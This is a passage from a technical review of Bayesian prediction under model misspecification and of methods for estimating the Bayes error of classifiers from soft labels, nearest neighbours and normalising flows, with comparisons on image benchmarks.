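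Morningstar and colleagues approach the predictive risk differently. They draw m parameter values from ρ, average their forecasts, and take the log loss of the average. Their training loss, PAC^m, is

−(1/n) Σ_i E[log((1/m) Σ_j p(x_i|θ_j))] + D(ρ‖π)/(βn)

where θ_1, …, θ_m are independent draws from ρ and β sets the strength of the prior. With m = β = 1, the minimiser is the Bayesian posterior. As m grows, the first term falls towards the predictive risk on the training data. In code, the change can be a single line, which averages probabilities before taking the logarithm instead of after.

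With the fair coin and equal weights, the expected value of the first term is 1.32 bits for m = 1. For m = 2, the two draws differ half the time and then average 0.5, so the value falls to 1.16 bits. For m = 4, it is 1.07 bits. If all the weight is on one candidate, the value stays at 1.32 bits for every m, so there is already a reason to keep both candidates at m = 2.

Morningstar and colleagues prove a PAC-Bayes guarantee for this loss. The guarantee includes a slack term that does not depend on ρ. Their upper bound on this term grows with m and, for fixed β, does not shrink as n grows. The theorem is therefore better support for the form of the loss than for a claim that the gap is small. They advise against making m very large.

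Their first example fits a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean to five points. The true distribution is a mixture of two normals, each with standard deviation 2, whose means are 8 apart. The maximum likelihood fit is 12 bits from the truth, and the Bayesian posterior predictive is 9.6 bits from it. With infinite data the Bayesian result would be slightly worse, at 10.0 bits, because the posterior would lose its remaining spread. PAC^m in the limit of large m reaches 0.38 bits with the same five points. The example suits PAC^m perfectly, because some mixture of the model's normals reproduces the true distribution exactly.

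They then trained small neural networks on 10,000 points from each of three regression tasks, all with a normal likelihood of fixed variance. The table gives the divergence between the true and learned predictive distributions. The first column gives results for the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the usual loss for approximating a Bayesian posterior.

| What the model gets wrong | ELBO | Masegosa's loss | PAC^m |
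|---|---|---|---|
| Noise larger than assumed | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise that varies with the input | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Two separate clusters of targets | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

In the third task, the networks trained with the other two losses mostly predicted the mean of the two clusters, where there was often no data. A more flexible approximate posterior did not solve this for the ELBO, which then had a divergence of 14.19. Giving the likelihood two components made the model well-specified, and all three losses then worked well. Morningstar and colleagues accept that a mixture model is a valid alternative but find such models harder to fit.

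Their image experiments are less clear-cut. The networks predicted the bottom half of a picture from the top half, treating the pixels as independent. PAC^m improved the predictions as m increased, but the gains levelled off or reversed once m approached the number of images in a training batch. They suggest the cause is either the growing slack or noisy gradients.

Frazier and Knoblauch (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, develop the same idea into a replacement for the posterior that converges to the mixture with the lowest predictive risk. If the family contains the truth, the replacement concentrates on the true member, as an ordinary posterior does, but otherwise it can stay spread out indefinitely. It is harder to sample from than an ordinary posterior because its density has no simple formula. McLatchie and Sharrock (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented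 posteriors*, derive an approximation whose density can be computed at each point, so standard sampling algorithms apply.

### When the posterior fails to concentrate

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case in which the posterior predicts badly because it fails to concentrate, unlike the example of the two biased coins, where concentration causes the bad predictions.

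A fair coin toss determined how each example was generated. On tails, the inputs were independent standard normal variables, and the target was 0.1 times the sum of the first four plus noise of variance 1/20. On heads, all the inputs and the target were zero. The learner chose among linear models with 0 to 50 inputs, each assuming the same noise variance for all examples. The model with four inputs contains the true regression function, and with a noise variance of 1/40 it is also the closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

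The examples at zero lie exactly on the true function, but the posterior still moved towards models with many more than four inputs, whose squared error was far above that of the best model. The posterior recovered only at very large sample sizes, and it needed even more data when the list went up to 100 inputs. When the noise really was constant, standard Bayes performed very well with either list.

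The cause is the way a linear model's forecast variance depends on the input. For a given noise variance σ², the posterior predictive variance at input x is

σ²(1 + xΣxᵀ)

where Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. At the zero examples only the intercept matters, so the variance is close to σ². Elsewhere, each uncertain coefficient adds to it. A model with many inputs and a small σ² can therefore imitate noise that vanishes at zero and is large elsewhere. This brings its log loss below that of the best single model, which has to use 1/40 everywhere. But the extra coefficients fit noise, so the mean of the forecast is poor.

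The result does not contradict the oracle inequality, which concerns log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who cares about log loss. But the learner does poorly on squared error and underestimates how large that error is.

Their remedy is a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior_η(θ) ∝ π(θ) p(data|θ)^η

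With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. With η = 1/2, two examples count as much as one does under Bayes' rule. Their SafeBayes algorithm tries a grid of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each η, it goes through the data in order and adds up the inferential loss on each next example. This is the average loss of single parameter values drawn from the tempered posterior. It then picks the η with the smallest total. Choosing η by the loss of the averaged forecast fails because the imitation that caused the trouble lowers that loss, so the chosen η stays close to 1.

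SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was right and far better when it was wrong. To reach the same squared error, it needed about twice as many examples in the experiment with the wrong model as in the one with the right model. That is about as good as one could expect, since half the examples in the wrong-model experiment were identical.

Grünwald and van Ommen concede that the experiment is "evilly chosen" and that how much the effect matters in real data needs further study. They show the failure only in simulation. Bayes eventually recovers when the list of models is finite, so they infer, but do not prove, that it would never recover with an infinite list.

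Masegosa objects to SafeBayes's aim of making the posterior concentrate on the best single member, and considers this concentration the main reason for poor forecasts under misspecification. The two positions concern different losses. Under log loss, a mixture may be much better than any member, and concentrating loses that advantage. In the linear example, the best member already has the right mean, so concentrating on it gives the lowest squared error.

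Tempering helps little with the fair coin. The imbalance between heads and tails grows like √n, so with an exponent of η the posterior takes 1/η² times as many tosses to swing as far. With η = 0.1, the loss after 1,000 tosses is about 1.2 bits, roughly the same as for standard Bayes after 10 tosses, and the limit is still 1.32 bits.

Tempering can also correct the posterior's spread. For the repeating source, η = 1/9 gives the estimated bias the right variance, but the forecast's loss stays at 1 bit per symbol. Jewson notes that with several parameters, a single η cannot in general correct the spread of all of them, since each may need a different adjustment.

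### A wrong prior and a wrong family

The oracle inequality bounds the extra loss from a bad prior. If the true source is on the learner's list with prior probability π_j, the total extra loss is at most log₂(1/π_j) bits, however long the sequence. For a prior probability of one in a million, that is at most 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per symbol over 1,000 symbols. When the model family is wrong, the extra loss is a fixed amount per symbol, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

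Feder and Urbanke's coin experiments include both cases. On coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, the loss of the network trained on all biases exceeded that of the network trained on only those two by less than 0.01 bits per toss. Feder and Urbanke also tested both networks on a coin with bias 0.4. For this coin, the posterior under the two-bias prior settles on 0.2, and the regret tends to the divergence between the 0.4 and 0.2 coins, which is 0.151 bits per toss. After 256 tosses, the two-bias network had a regret of 0.130 bits, compared with 0.003 for the network trained on all biases.

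The two networks differ only in their priors, but a prior that gives no probability to the truth or its neighbourhood has the same effect as a model family that excludes it. The extra error from a wrong prior fades with more data only if the prior doesn't rule out the truth.

The two-bias network's regret was also slightly lower than that of the Bayes predictor it had learned to imitate. This is possible because that predictor is optimal for a prior that never produces a coin with bias 0.4.

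### Permuted labels

For a larger test, Feder and Urbanke used a transformer trained on the 64-symbol source, in which each symbol encodes a pair of values, U and V, from separate Markov chains. They relabeled the symbols with a random permutation that stayed fixed for the whole sequence. The sequences were as predictable as before, but the pairs that the network had learned to read from the symbols no longer followed separate chains.

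The Bayes predictor for the training family can only fit a product of two chains. On the permuted sequences, its regret per symbol tends to

H(U′|U) + H(V′|V) − H(U′, V′|U, V)

where U′ and V′ are the next values. This is the information about the next symbol that two separate chains cannot use, just as independent tosses could not use the 0.531 bits between neighbours.

| Regret in bits | Less predictable source | More predictable source |
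|---|---|---|
| Limit, calculated from the source | 0.966 | 2.237 |
| Bayes predictor, after 1,024 symbols | 1.039 | 2.299 |
| Two-layer transformer, after 1,024 symbols | 1.040 | 2.309 |

For the more predictable source, 2.237 of the transformer's 2.309 bits of regret come from the wrong model family, 0.062 from the finite length of the sequence, and 0.010 from the transformer's difference from the Bayes predictor. With the original labels, the same transformer had a regret of 0.066 bits. A predictor using the permuted source's true distribution would have a loss of 3.11 bits per symbol. The product model's loss is 5.34 bits even in the limit, not far below the 6 bits of a uniform guess.

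The networks agreed less closely with the Bayes predictor early on than at the end. After 32 symbols, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits higher than the Bayes predictor's, and the regret of two four-layer networks was about 0.06 bits higher.

The architecture does not impose this limit, because two-layer transformers of similar design learned 64-symbol chains in context when Feder and Urbanke trained them on a family in which each symbol has its own independent transition probabilities. The network in the permutation test was trained only on products of two chains, and it kept predicting as if the sequence were such a product even after 1,024 symbols of contrary evidence.

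### A source that changes partway

A source that changes during the sequence also falls outside the training family. Feder and Urbanke used the same product source with its original labels, but redrew the transition probabilities of one value or both after 256 symbols. The Bayes predictor for the training family is derived for a source that never changes, so it keeps averaging evidence from before the change with evidence from after it.

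Because this predictor treats the two values separately, changing both should add twice as much regret as changing one. At the end of the sequence, with the more predictable source, changing one value added 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret, so changing both should add 0.345 bits. The measured increase was 0.350. This alone is a weak test of Bayesian behaviour, because any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would pass it. The regrets themselves are stronger evidence, since with both values changed the transformer's was 0.416 bits and the Bayes predictor's was 0.417.

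A simpler version with coins shows how long old evidence continues to affect predictions. The bias was 0.2 for the first 128 tosses and 0.8 afterwards. By toss 256, the evidence from the two halves nearly canceled, so the two-bias Bayes predictor still had not settled on 0.8. Its expected regret was 0.569 bits, and the network's was 0.598. When the bias changed after 64 tosses instead, the later evidence outweighed the earlier evidence by toss 256, and the regret was close to zero.

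The two-bias network did not always match the Bayes predictor. When the coin's bias changed at toss 128, the network's regret at toss 228 was 0.17 bits lower, so it was adapting faster than the rule it approximates. Training constrains a network's predictions only on sequences that can plausibly occur in training, and a sequence from a coin that switches from 0.2 to 0.8 halfway through is very unlikely under either bias.

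### Inputs from a different distribution

A milder kind of shift changes only the distribution of the inputs. Wakayama and Suzuki consider a network trained on regression prompts with inputs from one distribution and tested on prompts with inputs from another, with the same tasks and noise. The posterior mean for a given prompt does not depend on how the inputs were drawn, so the shift does not change the Bayes predictor. But the network may have learned that predictor well only on prompts like those in its training data.

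They bound the resulting change in the Bayes gap using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move prompts from the first distribution to turn it into the second. Let W_k be this distance for prompts with k examples. Then

|Bayes gap after − Bayes gap before| ≤ 2(B_M + B_f)(L + Λ) × average of W_k

where B_M and B_f are the largest possible sizes of the network's output and of the true function. L limits how quickly the Bayes predictor can change with the prompt, and Λ does the same for the network. A smoother network therefore has a stronger guarantee, and Wakayama and Suzuki suggest limiting its sensitivity, for example by constraining the size of its weight matrices.

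The bound guarantees that a small enough shift does little harm, but it is too loose to estimate how much. Suppose both sizes are 1, L + Λ is 2 and distances are not raised to a power. Moving every input by 0.1 in the same direction then gives a W_k of at least 0.2, because the examples and the new input each contribute 0.1. The bound on the change is therefore at least 1.6, which is large for a Bayes gap that can never exceed 4.

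The posterior variance can change too, since some inputs are harder to predict than others. For a linear function with unknown slope, inputs far from zero have a larger posterior variance than inputs near it. A network's total error can therefore rise after a shift even if the network still matches the Bayes predictor exactly.

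## How can the Bayes risk be estimated from real data?

Any classifier's error rate is an upper bound on the Bayes error, because no classifier can have an error rate below the Bayes error. Estimating a lower bound requires either an assumption about the distribution or more than one label per input.

### Why ordinary data give only an upper estimate

If a classifier gets 4% of 10,000 new examples wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error is below 5.2%, and so is the Bayes error. This test doesn't give a lower bound on the Bayes error.

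To see why a lower estimate is harder, suppose there are a trillion equally likely inputs. If the label is a new coin toss every time an input comes up, the Bayes error is 0.5. If a single coin toss fixed each input's label permanently, the Bayes error is zero. A sample of 10,000 examples will almost never contain the same input twice, and without repeats its labels are independent coin tosses in both cases, so no calculation on such a sample can distinguish them.

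Estimators that use one label per input therefore assume that nearby inputs have similar class probabilities, or that the distribution has a particular form.

### Inverting the nearest-neighbour bound

By the Cover–Hart bound, the limiting error R_NN of the nearest-neighbour classifier is at most 2R\*(1 − R\*) for two classes. Solving for R\* gives an interval:

(1 − √(1 − 2R_NN))/2 ≤ R\* ≤ R_NN

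If a nearest-neighbour classifier has an error of 18% on a two-class problem, the Bayes error is between 10% and 18%. For C classes, the lower bound is R_NN/(1 + √(1 − C·R_NN/(C − 1))), where R_NN is the nearest-neighbour error. Taking a vote among k neighbours narrows the interval. For two classes and k above 2, the lower bound is R_k/(1 + √(1/k)), where R_k is the error of the k-neighbour vote, so an error of 12% with k = 25 means the Bayes error is between 10% and 12%.

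These intervals hold only in the limit of infinite data. In a finite sample, the nearest neighbour may be far away. This usually raises the measured error above its limiting value, so the whole interval can lie above the Bayes error. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, found that on real images every estimator they tried needed the raw pixels to be suitably transformed, for example into the features of a pretrained network. Such features bring similar images closer together, but they can also raise the Bayes error, as any processing of the inputs can.

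### Measuring the overlap between classes

The Bayes error is high when the class distributions overlap, so another approach estimates a divergence between them. Most divergence estimators count the examples in small balls of radius ε. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) write in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* that this takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ examples in d dimensions. With ε = 0.1 and ten features, that is roughly ten billion examples.

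The Henze–Penrose divergence can be estimated without such balls by using a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects all the examples. The method counts the lines that join examples from different classes. Joined examples, like nearest neighbours, are close together in a large sample. With two classes, the fraction of lines that join different classes therefore tends to the limiting nearest-neighbour error, E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))], where η(x) is the probability of the positive class at x. The tree and the nearest-neighbour error thus give the same interval for the Bayes risk when data are unlimited.

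Kernel density estimation models each class directly. It places a small bell curve on every example, adds up the curves in each class, and applies Bayes' rule to the resulting densities. The width of the curves strongly affects the estimate, and the best width depends on the unknown distribution.

### Fitting a flow with a known Bayes error

Theisen and colleagues compute the exact Bayes error of an approximate distribution. They train a normalising flow, an invertible neural network T that turns a Gaussian vector z into an image x = T(z). The Gaussian for each class j has its own mean μ_j, and all classes share a covariance matrix Σ.

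An invertible function does not change the Bayes error, because undoing it recovers the original inputs. The Bayes error of the flow's images therefore equals that of the Gaussian classes. For two equally common classes, it is

1 − Φ(½‖Σ^(−1/2)(μ₁ − μ₂)‖)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Means two standard deviations apart give 15.9%. With more classes the calculation needs numerical integration, which is efficient because the shared covariance makes all the class boundaries flat.

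The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the flow fits the real distribution. The Bayes errors of the real and fitted distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. But calculating this distance requires knowing the real distribution. The flow's test log loss doesn't measure the distance either, because it also includes the unknown entropy of the data.

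Theisen and colleagues estimated a Bayes error higher than the published test error of an existing classifier on six of the eleven image datasets they analysed. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the estimate was 2.46% and the published error was 0.3%. The method is more convincing as a way to produce realistic artificial data, because the Bayes error of the images the flow generates is known. Multiplying the covariance Σ by a constant makes the artificial task easier or harder.

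### Averaging soft labels

A second label for each input would distinguish the two coin-toss worlds, because the two labels would disagree half the time in the first world and never in the second. More generally, if two annotators' labels for x are independent draws from the true class probabilities, they disagree with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). The disagreement rate can then replace R_NN in the nearest-neighbour interval, without any assumption about nearby inputs.

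A soft label is more informative than a pair of ordinary labels. Let c_i be the true probability of the positive class for item i. The best classifier errs on that item with probability min(c_i, 1 − c_i), so Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, estimate the Bayes error by the average

R̂ = (1/n) Σ_i min(c_i, 1 − c_i)

Soft labels of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 give (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5)/3, or 0.27. The estimator is unbiased. Each term lies between 0 and 1/2, so by Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

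|R̂ − R\*| ≤ √(log(2/δ)/(8n))

With 10,000 items, the estimate is within 0.007 of the Bayes error with 95% confidence. The bound does not depend on the number of features because the estimator never uses the inputs. A hospital could apply the estimator to doctors' stated confidence in their diagnoses without releasing any patient records.

Ishida and colleagues also show that soft labels for positive cases alone are enough if the overall share π of positives is known. Writing r for the soft label of a positive case, the Bayes error is

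π(1 − E[max(0, 2 − 1/r) | positive])

This works because positive cases with soft label r appear in proportion to r. Multiplying by r turns max(0, 2 − 1/r) into max(0, 2r − 1), and r − max(0, 2r − 1) = min(r, 1 − r).

Using a trained classifier's own probabilities as the soft labels tended to underestimate the Bayes error in three of four simulations with Gaussian classes. Ishida and colleagues attribute the underestimates to the overconfidence of neural networks.

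### The bias from having few annotators

True class probabilities are rarely available, so researchers often ask several people to label each item and use the share of positive labels as an estimate. This share is right on average, but the Bayes error computed from it is too low on average. Suppose an item is equally likely to be labeled positive or negative, so its true contribution to the Bayes error is 0.5. Three annotators all agree with probability 1/4, which gives a contribution of zero. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives 1/3. The average is 0.25, half the true value.

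This happens because min(c, 1 − c) is concave, so random variation in c lowers its average. The table gives the average contribution of items with different amounts of ambiguity.

| Probability of the less likely class | 3 annotators | 10 annotators | 50 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.377 | 0.444 |
| 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.353 | 0.395 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With one annotator, the estimated Bayes risk is zero, whatever its true value. Adding more items does not reduce the bias, which depends only on the number of labels per item.

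Ishida and colleagues proved that the bias vanishes as m grows, but their bound exceeds 0.4 for 10,000 items with 50 labels each, while the Bayes error itself cannot exceed 0.5. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the bias is never upward and that its size is at most

E[min{ η(1 − η)/(m|2η − 1|), √(π/(2m)) }]

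where π is the number 3.14…. For clear-cut items the first term is smaller, and the bias falls as 1/m. For evenly split items it falls only as 1/√m.

A version of this bound needs only an upper limit on the Bayes error, because few items can be ambiguous when the Bayes error is low. Ushio and colleagues apply it to CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They group the classes into animals and objects, take a classifier's test error of 0.05% as the upper limit, and find a bias of at most 0.00276. But that test error is for the original labels, and the CIFAR-10H labels are less certain. With an upper limit of 0.5%, which is about what the CIFAR-10H labels suggest, the same formula allows a bias of up to 0.0095.

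The bias disappears if someone knows which class is more likely for each item. The estimator then averages the share of each item's labels that give the less likely class, without taking a minimum, and is unbiased even with one label per item. However, knowing the more likely class for every item means knowing the Bayes classifier's predictions. With one label per item, the estimate is that classifier's test error.

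### Correcting distorted soft labels

Soft labels can also be systematically wrong. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only tiny versions of the photographs, whereas the original labels came from searches for larger images, which people then checked. Averaging over the CIFAR-10H soft labels gives a Bayes risk estimate higher than the test error of a good classifier on the original labels, which would be impossible if both described the same task.

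Ushio and colleagues show that calibrating the soft labels, so that, for example, 70% of the items with a soft label of 0.7 are positive, is not enough to ensure a correct estimate. If two equally common classes never overlap, the Bayes error is zero, but giving every item a soft label of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and produces an estimate of 0.5. In general, calibrated soft labels give the lowest error achievable from the soft label alone, which is higher than the Bayes error if the soft label omits useful information about the item.

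Ushio and colleagues therefore assume that the distorted soft labels still rank the items correctly, and that each item also has one ordinary label from the true distribution. Their method, isotonic calibration, has three steps:

1. Sort the items by their distorted soft labels.
2. Find the non-decreasing sequence of numbers with the smallest squared distance from the ordinary labels.
3. Use these numbers as c_i in the average of min(c_i, 1 − c_i).

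If six sorted items have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the closest non-decreasing sequence is 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. The estimated Bayes error is (½ + ½)/6, or about 0.17. The estimate is unreliable with so few items, because the labels can fall in the right order by chance, and the estimate is then zero.

When the ranking is right, the error of the estimate is at most of order n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for true soft labels. If the soft labels also contain random noise with standard deviation σ, the bound gains a term proportional to σ that does not shrink as items are added. In the noisy case, the distortion must also never be nearly flat, because small errors in a flat region correspond to large errors in the true probability.

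### More than two classes

Jeong, Cardone and Dytso (2023), in *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification*, average one minus the largest class probability over all the soft labels. With M classes, the estimate is within

(1 − 1/M) √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of the Bayes error with probability at least 1 − δ. For two classes this is the same as Ishida and colleagues' bound.

Noise can cause larger errors when there are more classes, because the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be too large. For M classes, Jeong and colleagues bound the large-sample error by a(M − 1)/(M + 1) when each entry of a soft label has independent noise distributed uniformly between −a and a. The bound is 0.33a for two classes and 0.82a for ten.

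One proposed method averages all the labels for the same item to identify its most likely class, then averages one minus each label's value for that class. This is algebraically equivalent to averaging the labels first and then applying the original formula, so it has the same downward bias when each item has few labels.

When each item has only one label, one method averages the labels of all examples within a chosen distance of that item. In a simulation with four classes and two features, its estimate converged to the Bayes error after about 10,000 examples. But the method uses the inputs, so it depends on nearby examples having similar class probabilities. To protect against a few badly corrupted labels, one can also divide the data into groups, estimate the Bayes error in each, and take the median.

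### Balanced error, AUC and fairness

The Bayes error can be uninformative when one class is rare. Suppose 10% of patients have a warning sign, 30% of those with the sign have a disease, and nobody without the sign has the disease. Always predicting "healthy" attains the Bayes error of 3%. The balanced error, which averages the error rates on sick and healthy patients, is 50% for this rule. Predicting disease for everyone with the sign lowers it to 3.6%.

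Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, estimate the lowest possible balanced error from soft labels. (BER here stands for balanced error rate, although other papers use it for the Bayes error rate.) If θ is the share of positives, the optimum is

E[½ min{η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ)}]

The best rule predicts "positive" when η is above θ, not when it is above 1/2. The same paper estimates the highest possible AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative. For two independent items with class probabilities η and η′, it is

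1 − E[min{η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)}] / (2θ(1 − θ))

In the disease example, this is 0.964. The estimate replaces each expectation with an average over items or pairs. The error bound for the AUC is √(log(2/δ)/(θ(1 − θ)n)), which is large when one class is rare. With 10,000 items and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.04 when the classes are balanced and 0.19 when 1% of items are positive. If the soft labels are distorted, isotonic calibration can be used as before.

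Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest error that is possible under a fairness requirement. One such requirement, demographic parity, limits the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The best classifier then uses a different threshold for each group:

½ + λ/(2π₁) and ½ − λ/(2π₀)

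where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population. With λ = 0, this is the ordinary Bayes classifier. With equal groups and λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4. The predictions that change are those for items near 1/2, where a change adds least to the error.

Sharma and colleagues estimate the thresholds from one part of the soft labels and measure error and unfairness on the rest. Varying λ traces the whole trade-off between the two. Their method also handles equal opportunity, which compares the groups' true positive rates. The theory assumes that the soft labels are accurate and continuously distributed. They also tried soft labels from a logistic regression, but the resulting curve is a true limit only if that model's probabilities are right.

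### Testing estimators by adding label noise

The Bayes error of a real dataset is unknown, but Renggli and colleagues' FeeBee test changes it by a known amount. For each example, with probability ρ, it replaces the label by one drawn uniformly from all C classes. This changes the probability of class y from η_y to (1 − ρ)η_y + ρ/C. The most likely class stays the same, and the Bayes error becomes

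R\*_ρ = R\* + ρ(1 − 1/C − R\*)

R\* is still unknown, but it lies between zero and the best published error s, so R\*_ρ lies between ρ(1 − 1/C) and s + ρ(1 − 1/C − s). With ten classes, s = 0.5% and ρ = 0.5, the range is only 45% to 45.25%. FeeBee repeats this for a series of noise levels and penalises estimates in proportion to how far they fall outside the range. A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always returns the error of random guessing scores 1.

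Renggli and colleagues tested lower and upper estimates separately. The table gives lower-estimate scores on three image datasets and two sets of film reviews.

| Dataset | One neighbour | Several neighbours | Henze–Penrose | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| IMDB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
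| SST2 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Nearest-neighbour methods did best overall, although none did well on the film reviews. No method was consistently best for upper estimates. The scores are optimistic because Renggli and colleagues chose the features and settings that gave each method its best score. In practice, one might choose the settings that give the lowest estimate on the original data. This choice worked almost as well for the one-neighbour and Henze–Penrose methods but could be much worse for the others.

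The test is weak when s is high. On Yelp reviews, where s was 27.8%, the method with several neighbours scored 0.00 even though its estimates clearly tracked the added noise poorly.

Ushio and colleagues (2025) used FeeBee to compare ways of calibrating soft labels. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve, were among the best on most datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they scored 0.0024 and 0.0026, while beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, scored 0.088. Averaging labels within bins scored 0.0025 with 10 bins and 0.0083 with 25. Platt scaling has no guarantee like the one for isotonic calibration, and Ushio and colleagues do not explain why it performs well. The 2026 paper extends FeeBee to balanced error and AUC.

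### Simulations of difficult cases

FeeBee's added noise affects all inputs equally, whereas natural ambiguity is often concentrated where classes meet. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) simulated such ambiguity using two classes with known distributions. They ran at least 2,500 simulations for each combination of shape, number of features and sample size, with Bayes errors from 1% to 49%. They wanted 95% of the estimation errors to fall within a range less than 5 percentage points wide.

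The table gives the width of that range for the best general-purpose estimator in each case, with 2,500 examples per class.

| Shape of the classes | 2 features | 4 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster each | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Alternating clusters | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Clusters and a sphere | 2.6 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Concentric spheres | 2.6 | 4.8 | 12.1 |

Some of this variation is unavoidable. With 1,000 examples per class, even the true Bayes classifier's measured error had a range of 3.6 points. Wheat and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 examples per class for two features, 2,000 for three and 2,500 for four.

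Nearest neighbours were again the most accurate overall. For each dataset, Wheat and colleagues tried every odd k from 1 to 199 and kept the lowest error rate. With few features, this error rate was the best estimate of the Bayes risk. With more features it became too high, and the midpoint or lower end of the nearest-neighbour interval was often better. The number of features at which this happened depended on the shape of the classes, which is unknown in real data. Kernel density estimation became much less accurate as features were added. On the alternating clusters, its estimate was typically off by 1.6 percentage points with two features and by 28 with ten.

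### Which estimator suits which data

Soft labels are the best option for images and text, where distances between raw inputs mean little, provided that the labels describe the same task as the classifier's test labels. Without soft labels, nearest neighbours are a reasonable choice when the dataset has a few numerical features and thousands of examples.

| Data available | Suitable estimator | Likely error |
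|---|---|---|
| True class probabilities | Average of min(c, 1 − c) | None on average |
| Dozens of labels per item | The same average, using label shares | Slightly too low |
| Distorted scores and one label per item | Isotonic calibration | Too high if the ranking is poor |
| A few features, one label per item | Lowest error over many values of k | Small with enough examples |
| Images or text, one label per item | Nearest neighbours on pretrained features | Usually too high |

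## How close are classifiers and language models in use to the floor?

On the few image datasets where dozens of people labelled each picture, good classifiers come within half a percentage point of the estimated Bayes risk. The gap for language models is much less certain, because researchers estimate the floor of their training loss by extrapolating a fitted curve. On many other benchmarks, scores stay below 100% for reasons unrelated to the Bayes risk, such as mistakes in the answer key.

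### Image classifiers

Ishida and colleagues collected about 67 labels for each test picture in Fashion-MNIST and called the result Fashion-MNIST-H. They put shirts, coats, dresses and similar clothes in one class and everything else in the other. From the soft labels, they estimated a Bayes error of 3.48%. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, and scored it against labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers. Its error was 3.85%, about a tenth of which was above the estimated floor. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because having a limited number of labels per picture biases the estimated floor downwards.

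The floor estimated from the CIFAR-10H labels is too high for the original CIFAR-10 labels, because the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only shrunken pictures. The Vision Transformer, a network that applies attention to patches of an image, had an error below this floor on all four binary tasks made by dividing the ten classes into two groups. Ishida and colleagues first suspected overfitting to the test set, since earlier work had found that about 3% of the test pictures had duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. But the error was still below the estimate on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. When they scored the network against CIFAR-10H labels instead, its error equaled or slightly exceeded the estimated floor.

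The floor for the original labels is much lower. The Vision Transformer got five of the 10,000 pictures wrong when telling animals from objects, so if the test set is a fair sample, the Bayes error is below about 0.11% with 95% confidence. When Ushio and colleagues calibrated the CIFAR-10H labels, their estimate of the Bayes error fell to a far more plausible level.

The flow-based study by Theisen and colleagues covers more datasets but is less reliable. The table compares some of its estimates with the best published errors in 2021.

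| Dataset | Estimated Bayes error | Best published error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.76% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits), 47 balanced classes | 9.47% | 8.95% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 16.4% | 24.0% |

The estimate is probably too high where the published error is below it. Theisen and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN have too few examples for the flow to learn their distributions well. The 16.4% estimate for EMNIST may be no more accurate, so it is weak evidence that classifiers could improve by eight percentage points. Theisen and colleagues also point out that researchers had published little on that version of EMNIST.

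Their results on artificial pictures, whose Bayes error is known, are stronger evidence. A Wide-ResNet, a larger relative of ResNet-18, came close to the optimum on easy versions of artificial Fashion-MNIST, but the gap widened as the classes overlapped more. At the flow's normal setting, the gap was substantial even with 60,000 training pictures. A classifier can therefore be near the floor on an easy task and well above it on a harder task of the same kind.

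### Predicting which papers a conference accepts

Ishida and colleagues also estimated the Bayes error of acceptance decisions at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They averaged each paper's review scores, giving more weight to confident reviewers, and used the final decisions to convert the averages into probabilities of acceptance. Their estimate was 6.8% for 2017, 9.6% for 2022 and 8.0% for 2023. Ushio and colleagues later extended the data to 32,829 papers from 2017 to 2025.

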